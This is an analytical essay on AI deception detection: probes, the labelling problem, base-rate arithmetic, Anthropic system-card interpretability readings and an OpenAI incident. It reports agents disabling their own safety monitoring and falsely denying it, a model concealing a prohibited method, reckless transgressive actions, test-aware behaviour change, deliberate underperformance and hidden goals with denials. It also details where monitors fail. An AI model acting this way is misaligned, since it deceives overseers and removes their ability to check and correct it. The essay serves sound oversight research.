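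Lie detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Two probes and a classifier based on answers to unrelated questions had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on the models told to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models, where guessing gives 0.50. A separate model, which read the written reasoning, scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected for beliefs that appeared in the reasoning.

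The later *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results. On the largest models tested, most probes detected sabotage with an AUROC above 0.90. The researchers also questioned models with planted hidden goals. A judge that knew the goal labelled each denial, and the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor had flagged by reading the model's reasoning. Those labels are more reliable than a guess, but they leave out any lie that the monitor didn't flag.

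### The labelling problem

To show that a detector finds lies, researchers need examples in which the model believes the opposite of what it says. But working out what the model believes is already a form of lie detection, so the examples can include only lies that some other method has caught. Cooney and colleagues call this circular and credit the point to Smith and colleagues, who think a lack of well-labelled examples is the main obstacle to research on detecting deception.

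The problem is worse for strategic deception, because the label also depends on what the model is trying to do. Smith and colleagues distinguish it from conditioned deception, in which a cue triggers misleading behaviour. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. This is conditioned deception if the dog has only learned that whining opens the door, but strategic if it whines to make its owner believe it needs the toilet. One test is whether the dog tries something else when its owner is plainly sceptical, as a strategic deceiver should.

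The same choice arises with language models. Suppose researchers train one to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. It may have learned only a reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring some nationalities and penalised it for mentioning them, so it learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might have picked up a habit of harsher wording. If it was only a habit, a deception detector would be right not to flag it, but someone who had labelled the summaries as strategic deception would count that as a failure.

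Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and find none sufficient. The first is to detect statements that a model knows to be false, without trying to establish its intentions. This avoids having to identify the model's goal, but it still requires identifying what the model believes, since a model that says something false may instead be mistaken, be playing a role or have changed its mind.

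The second is to take labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. But any deception the model doesn't write about is then labelled honest, and a detector that only recognises talk of deception will appear to work perfectly. More capable models may also need to write down less of their reasoning, or may learn to disguise it.

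The third option is to plant a belief. Researchers know what they trained the model on, but they still have to find out whether it came to believe it, using the same questions and probes they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, asking about it no longer works. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest planting beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says, like the belief about the user's gender.

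A fourth approach is to study agents carrying out tasks, where what they do can contradict what they say. An agent that reports a clean test run and then deletes the log gives better evidence about its beliefs than a chatbot that contradicts itself. But behaviour in real tasks also has more possible innocent explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

The last option is to train the detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic deception. It might, since methods trained on simple examples have often worked more widely than expected. But nobody could demonstrate this without examples of strategic deception, and an overseer would need a demonstration before using a reading to justify any action with serious downsides.

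### How far agreement helps

Even if no single check can be trusted, several together might be more convincing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain belief, and each of three checks comes back positive 80% of the time if the model has the belief and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If all three are positive and their errors are independent, the chance that the model has the belief rises to 68%. If they always make the same errors, the second and third checks add nothing, and the chance rises only to 23%.

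The checks on planted beliefs are only partly independent of one another. Training a model on thousands of documents that treat a claim as true makes the claim more familiar and more likely as text, which can affect the model's answers, its stated probabilities and the probe's readings. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. If so, agreement between a model's answers and the probe could reflect familiarity alone.

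In principle, statisticians can estimate the error rates of three such checks from how often the checks agree, without knowing any right answers. This method assumes that the checks' errors are independent, and three checks aren't enough to test that assumption. Even if it holds, the agreement shows only that the checks have something in common, which could be belief, acceptance or the familiarity of the claim.

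Checks are more useful together when they would fail for different reasons. For a planted belief, researchers could combine a probe trained on unrelated facts, a task far from the training documents, an intervention on the activations and the effects of later training. They would also need to test claims they hadn't planted, to check that the model doesn't simply accept claims in general. Disagreements between checks can also be informative. Beliefs planted with the persuasive prompts passed the truth probe but failed in debate, which showed that a belief can pass the probe even if the model would easily give it up.

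Agreement is hardest to get for beliefs a model hides, because one of the checks is the model's behaviour. The gender models suggest a partial solution. Their French translations can reveal what gender they take the user to be, and a researcher can use that as the label when testing a probe on their denials. The translation and the denial are separate outputs, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting what the model says. But the label is correct only if the model still holds the belief while denying it. This assumption is reasonable when both outputs come from the same conversation, but weaker when they come from different ones.

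## What oversight uses belief readings for, and what errors cost

The harm from a wrong belief reading depends on the decision based on it. Mistakenly flagging one transcript may waste ten minutes of a reviewer's time, whereas wrongly concluding that a model has no hidden goals could lead a company to release it. Decisions also differ in which of the model's attitudes they depend on, such as its beliefs or its goals, and in how exact the reading must be.

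| Decision | What someone has to read | How exact the reading must be |
|---|---|---|
| Is this statement a lie? | The system's belief that the statement is false, at the time it makes the statement | The content must contradict the statement, and the belief must be the system's own, not a character's |
| Does the model think this is a test? | Its degree of belief that the present conversation is a test | It must concern this conversation, not tests in general |
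| Does the model have a hidden goal? | A goal | A rough theme is enough to start a search, but removing the goal requires knowing what it is |
| Is the model safe to release? | The absence of certain beliefs and goals | It must cover every persona and situation that matters, with a known rate of misses |
| Which responses should training reward? | Whatever attitude the developer wants to change | Even a small error matters if it always favours the same kind of response |

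Most existing tools read beliefs, so researchers usually look for a hidden goal indirectly, by asking the model whether it has the goal and checking whether it believes its denial. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model could sincerely deny having a harmful goal if it weren't aware enough of the goal to report it. They still see a good case for reading beliefs. A single dangerous action may be a mistake the model is unlikely to repeat, but evidence that it also had a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again. To carry out a long plan without getting caught, a model may also need to be aware of its goal in many different conversations.

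Developers can deal with some misleading behaviour without a belief reading. Smith and colleagues give the example of flattery, which developers can measure from what a model says and reduce with ordinary training. The researchers want deception detectors for models that know about such measurements and might work around them.

### What Anthropic reads from its models

Several of Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include readings of the model's internals. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic estimated which of the autoencoder's features affected the output. The labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral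 wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b*, from the same notes, an automated system also sampled transcripts during the later stages of training and checked them for features related to deception, reward hacking, test awareness and distress.

*Agentic AI* describes a case in which a model accidentally got the exact answer to an estimation question by a prohibited method, then tried to disguise how accurate its answer was. In this and similar cases, features associated with concealment were active during the relevant reasoning, even when the model's written reasoning contained no explicit sign of concealment. The transcripts already showed what the model had done, so the features served as extra evidence that it represented the act as concealment. Without the transcripts, the features would be much weaker evidence, because they might also activate when a model is looking for signs that someone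 else is hiding something.

In the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This belief reading affects what a developer should do next. A clearer instruction may solve the problem if the model doesn't know that an action is off limits, but it probably won't help if the model knows and goes ahead anyway. However, "transgressive" is ambiguous, since the model might represent that the user has forbidden the action, that people generally disapprove of it, or only that it is risky.

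Anthropic also measures whether its models treat an audit as a test. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the test awareness isn't connected to anything the model does, while a score of 6 or more means the readings connect it to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

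The scale sensibly asks whether the model uses the state as well as whether the state is present. But 43% is the rate of high scores, and the true rate of test awareness could be quite different. Suppose the procedure gives a high score to a share *d* of the transcripts in which awareness really shaped a choice, and to a share *f* of the others. If the true rate is *p*, then

0.43 = *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

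The true rate is 47% if *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, but 20% if *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.3. Finding out which estimate is right would require transcripts for which someone already knew the answer. Comparisons between models are safer, provided that *d* and *f* are about the same for each model.

The main complaint in cheema's post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes what Mythos 5.2 does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure this without reading activations. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task that tempted it to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

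These results are tentative, as peralice says, and come from one task, but they show why the size of the effect matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a model cheats in 7% of the transcripts where it thinks it is being tested and in 34% of the rest. If the model suspected a test in 43% of an audit's transcripts, the audit would find cheating in 22% overall, well below the 34% expected if the model never suspected a test.

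Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes another approach, in which Anthropic suppresses the model's internal representations of being tested and studies whether its behaviour changes. This comes closer to what an overseer needs than counting the transcripts in which the model shows awareness of being tested, because it estimates how those representations affect behaviour. It can still mislead for the same reasons as other interventions, such as other parts of the network compensating for what was suppressed.

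Internal readings are only part of Anthropic's case that its models are safe to use. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model in most situations is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to cause problems, on how the company trained its current models, and on its assessment of their alignment. It argues separately that safeguards would have some chance of preventing a catastrophe even if such misalignment existed. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

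In September, Anthropic said it had raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of what models had done in recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk was still low for the November models, but thinks that sorting models into such categories ultimately comes down to "vibes".

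Researchers at other companies put less weight on internal readings, at least in the work discussed here. According to *Telling FIBS*, the best current monitors read text. The paper also cites OpenAI's practice of reviewing an agent's actions and written reasoning. Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, consider the labelling problem unsolved.

### A false denial at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

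Whether the denial was a lie depends on what the agent believed when it answered. If it believed that it had weakened the monitoring, it lied, and OpenAI would have to find out what it was trying to achieve. If it believed that it had changed a setting with permission, and didn't count that as weakening the monitoring, OpenAI would need to give it clearer instructions. If it no longer had any active belief about the change, OpenAI would need a better record of its actions. A list of active features that included "monitoring" and "change" would be consistent with all three.

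Shkolnikov suggests ways to tell a lie from behaviour that only looks like one. An AI trader might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and then deny it a quarter of the time, even though nothing in the system favours deception. Sampling makes a language model's answers partly random in the same way. If OpenAI's agent gave a 90% probability to admitting the change and sampling happened to produce the denial, the answer was false even though a truthful one was much more likely. So researchers should look at the probabilities as well as the answer.

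A model might strongly prefer the denial without trying to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of false answer: denying something the model did, which protects it, and admitting to something it didn't do, which gains it nothing. A model that favours both is just unreliable. But a model with a habit of answering "no" would favour only the first and would look deceptive on this test. Shkolnikov also describes a stricter standard, under which the model's preference must change with what it could gain by misleading the listener. OpenAI could, for example, replay the conversation with a user who has clearly seen the logs. An agent that was trying to mislead should then become more likely to admit the change, while one with a habit of denial shouldn't.

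Researchers could do all of this by replaying conversations, without a belief reading. A good reading taken before anyone asked about the monitoring would show whether the agent already represented the monitoring as weaker, which these tests can't show.

Either mistake would do harm. If OpenAI treated a lie as a misunderstanding, it might rewrite its instructions and leave the agent's tendency to lie unchanged. If it treated a misunderstanding as a lie, it might train the model to confess more readily, and models can confess to things that aren't true. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, and it falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

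### How well deception probes do

Deception probes, unlike truth probes, are usually trained on a model's activations under instructions that encourage honesty and instructions that encourage deception. In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) averaged such a probe's score over each response and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

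Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and could match this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe classifies a whole response by its average score, but the code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing tests from 96% to 73.2%.

The 1% is fragile too, because it depends on which honest responses researchers use to set the threshold. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) discusses evidence that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play, perhaps because they detect creative writing instead of deception. A company whose customers write many stories could therefore see a far higher false alarm rate than the one measured on ordinary instructions.

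Later benchmarks gave mixed results. In *Liars' Bench* (2025), which Cooney and colleagues cite, Kretschmar and colleagues found that two existing types of detector did little better than chance in many settings. Cooney and colleagues got more encouraging results when they told 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. All four detectors they tried worked better on more capable models. But on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable, the best detector that used a single layer and didn't read the model's written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. That could mean catching 91% of lies and wrongly flagging 9% of honest answers. The same kinds of detector did much worse on models with lies trained into them.

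*Telling FIBS* reports the strongest results. The researchers looked for statements that the model believes are false, regardless of the model's intent. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts in which the text itself shows whether the model believes what it says, for instance because the model contradicts a result it has just received from a tool. To test a response, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in each of the two possible answers, and compared the probe's scores.

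In two sets of tests where some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best monitors that read only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. These scores are close, but AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for one large Qwen model caught more of the steps after a side task began than a text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

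These agents' own transcripts showed what they had done. The tests on hidden goals are more relevant to belief, because there the text doesn't show whether the model is lying. In one comparison, two models each denied having a certain goal, which only one of them had. With the written reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell which denial was false. The probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

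The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight trained models in the study, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately did badly at maths. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to an admission and a denial worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908, so for these models reading the activations added little to the information in the output probabilities.

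The researchers think the maths model didn't believe it had the goal in that context. Once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They also checked their explanation with activation describers, and it may be right. But the example might have created the belief, which would make this a different test. If researchers treat a probe's misses as evidence that the belief was absent, few results could count against the probe.

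Another of the eight models was trained to steer business customers who asked about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier users, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The researchers suggest that the persona free users talk to may "believe" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was working correctly, and an auditor who used only a free account would still have been misled about the model.

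### When almost every flag is wrong

Suppose that 10 out of a million responses are deceptive, and that a detector catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 deceptive responses and about 10,000 of the 999,990 honest ones. The share of flags that are right is

9.5 / (9.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.00095,

which is less than 0.1%, or about one flag in 1,050. If it takes ten minutes to check a flag, checking them all takes about 1,670 hours, or 175 hours for each deceptive response found.

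A second check with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. About nine deceptive responses and 100 honest ones would be flagged by both checks. About 8% of these flags would be correct, and a reviewer could get through all of them in 18 hours. A third such check would raise the share of correct flags to about 90%.

Overlapping features make that independence doubtful. A probe may flag an honest response that mentions exams and rules because the directions for those features overlap with its direction for deception. A second probe trained on the same activations is likely to make the same mistake. If it repeated all of the first probe's false alarms, 10,000 honest responses would still be flagged, and fewer than 0.1% of flags would be right. Even if it repeated only a tenth of them, about 1,000 would still be flagged, and fewer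 than 1% of flags would be right. A useful second check has to rely on something other than those activations, such as comparing what an agent said with the files it changed.

Long tasks make false alarms more likely, because an agent may take hundreds of steps. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest steps and its errors are independent, an honest task with 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. *Telling FIBS* reports detection rates for agents on single steps only, with thresholds set on the test data. It also warns that false alarms may be a challenge in real use.

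In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for half of the flags to be right. A developer could check whether a detector meets that standard by running it on ordinary responses. If nearly all of them are honest, the share flagged is close to the false-alarm rate. If the detector flagged none of about 300,000 honest responses, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

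How often flags need to be right depends on what people do in response to each one. If one flag in 1,050 is correct, acting on every flag makes sense only when catching one deceptive response is worth more than about 1,050 unnecessary actions. That might be true of reading a transcript, but it would not be true of stopping an important job halfway through or retraining a model because of one flag.

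A flag is more likely to be correct when deception is more common. If there is a 10% chance that a whole model is deceptive, and a detector with the same error rates judges the model once, a flag raises that chance to 91%.

### What silence is worth

An overseer who wants reassurance cares about the opposite case, in which the detector finds nothing. Start again with a 10% chance that the model is deceptive and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the detector catches deception at rate *d* and raises no flag, the chance that the model is deceptive becomes

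0.1(1 − *d*) / [0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9 × 0.99].

| Detection rate | Chance that the model is deceptive after no flag |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 73.2% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 10% |

In the last row, the detector flags deceptive and honest models equally often, so its silence means nothing.

Cooney and colleagues sketch how a developer might argue for a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of the company's control". With the numbers above, that would require a detection rate of at least 53%, and getting below 1% would require 91%. Published detectors have reached both figures on some tests. But researchers measured those rates on examples they could label, and because of the labelling problem, nobody knows the rate for strategic deception.

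An overseer can't solve this problem by assuming that the detector probably works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it catches 95% of cases and a 50% chance that it catches none. If it raises no flag, the chance of deception is 5.6%, slightly higher than with a detector known to catch half. Most of that remaining risk comes from the chance that the detector misses this kind of deception entirely.

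Repeating the test helps only if the misses are independent. If they are, ten conversations in which a detector with a 50% detection rate raises no alarm would lower the chance of deception from 10% to about 0.01%. But ten conversations on the free tier of the Bird Labs model would provide no more reassurance than one. The developer would also have to show that detection rates from test models apply to the real one, and Cooney and colleagues don't expect that anyone can yet show this with high confidence.

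### Signals that are useful without being beliefs

A defender of these tools can accept all of this and still want to use them to choose which responses people review. Suppose reviewers have time to read 10,000 of the million responses. If they choose at random, they can expect to find 0.1 deceptive ones. If they read 10,000 that the detector flagged, they can expect to find about 9.5, even though more than 99.9% of the flags are wrong. With a detector that caught only 20% of deceptive responses, they could still expect to find two. These numbers are the same whether the detector reads a belief, a state of acceptance or a general feature for trouble.

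Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. Under the "weak hope", a detector is one auditing tool among many and may respond to something that merely correlates with lying. Under the "strong hope", detectors could support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible but the strong one well beyond current methods. Probes also take far less compute to run than a second large model that reads every transcript, which is why *Telling FIBS* recommends them for any potentially risky deployment.

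The correlation does have to hold in the setting where someone uses it. A probe that also flags fiction as deception may work well for monitoring agents that only write code, but badly for a general chatbot. A reading of "test awareness" that actually responds to artificial prompts would help a developer decide which test prompts to rewrite, but it wouldn't show whether the model behaves well *because* it thinks it is in a test.

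An auditor searching for hidden goals can also start from a mere correlation, as long as they can confirm the result in some other way. For example, the activation descriptions that mentioned Russian only had to lead Anthropic's researchers to the faulty training examples, so it wouldn't have mattered much if Claude Opus 4.6 had never believed the user was Russian.

Developers can sometimes avoid having to read beliefs from the network by keeping a record outside it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose storing an agent's working assumptions in an explicit structure, with the evidence for each. A filter would limit or reject changes with little evidence behind them. They use "belief" for the entries in this record and don't claim that the model literally believes them. An overseer could then see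 which assumption changed and why, without interpreting any activations. But the record would be informative only if the agent acted on it, and a model with a hidden goal might act on assumptions it never wrote down.

Other uses require knowing what the model believes. A correlation would have given OpenAI a reason to look more closely at its agent's denial, but OpenAI would have to know that the agent believed otherwise to call the denial a lie. When a detector flags nothing, that result can't support releasing a model unless someone knows how often the detector misses the problem they are worried about.

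Using a belief reader in training is risky even if the reader is fairly accurate. If a developer penalised every flagged response, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 penalties for every million honest responses, and these errors wouldn't be random. A reader that confused fiction with deception would teach the model to write less fiction. Training a model against a reader can also make the reader less reliable.
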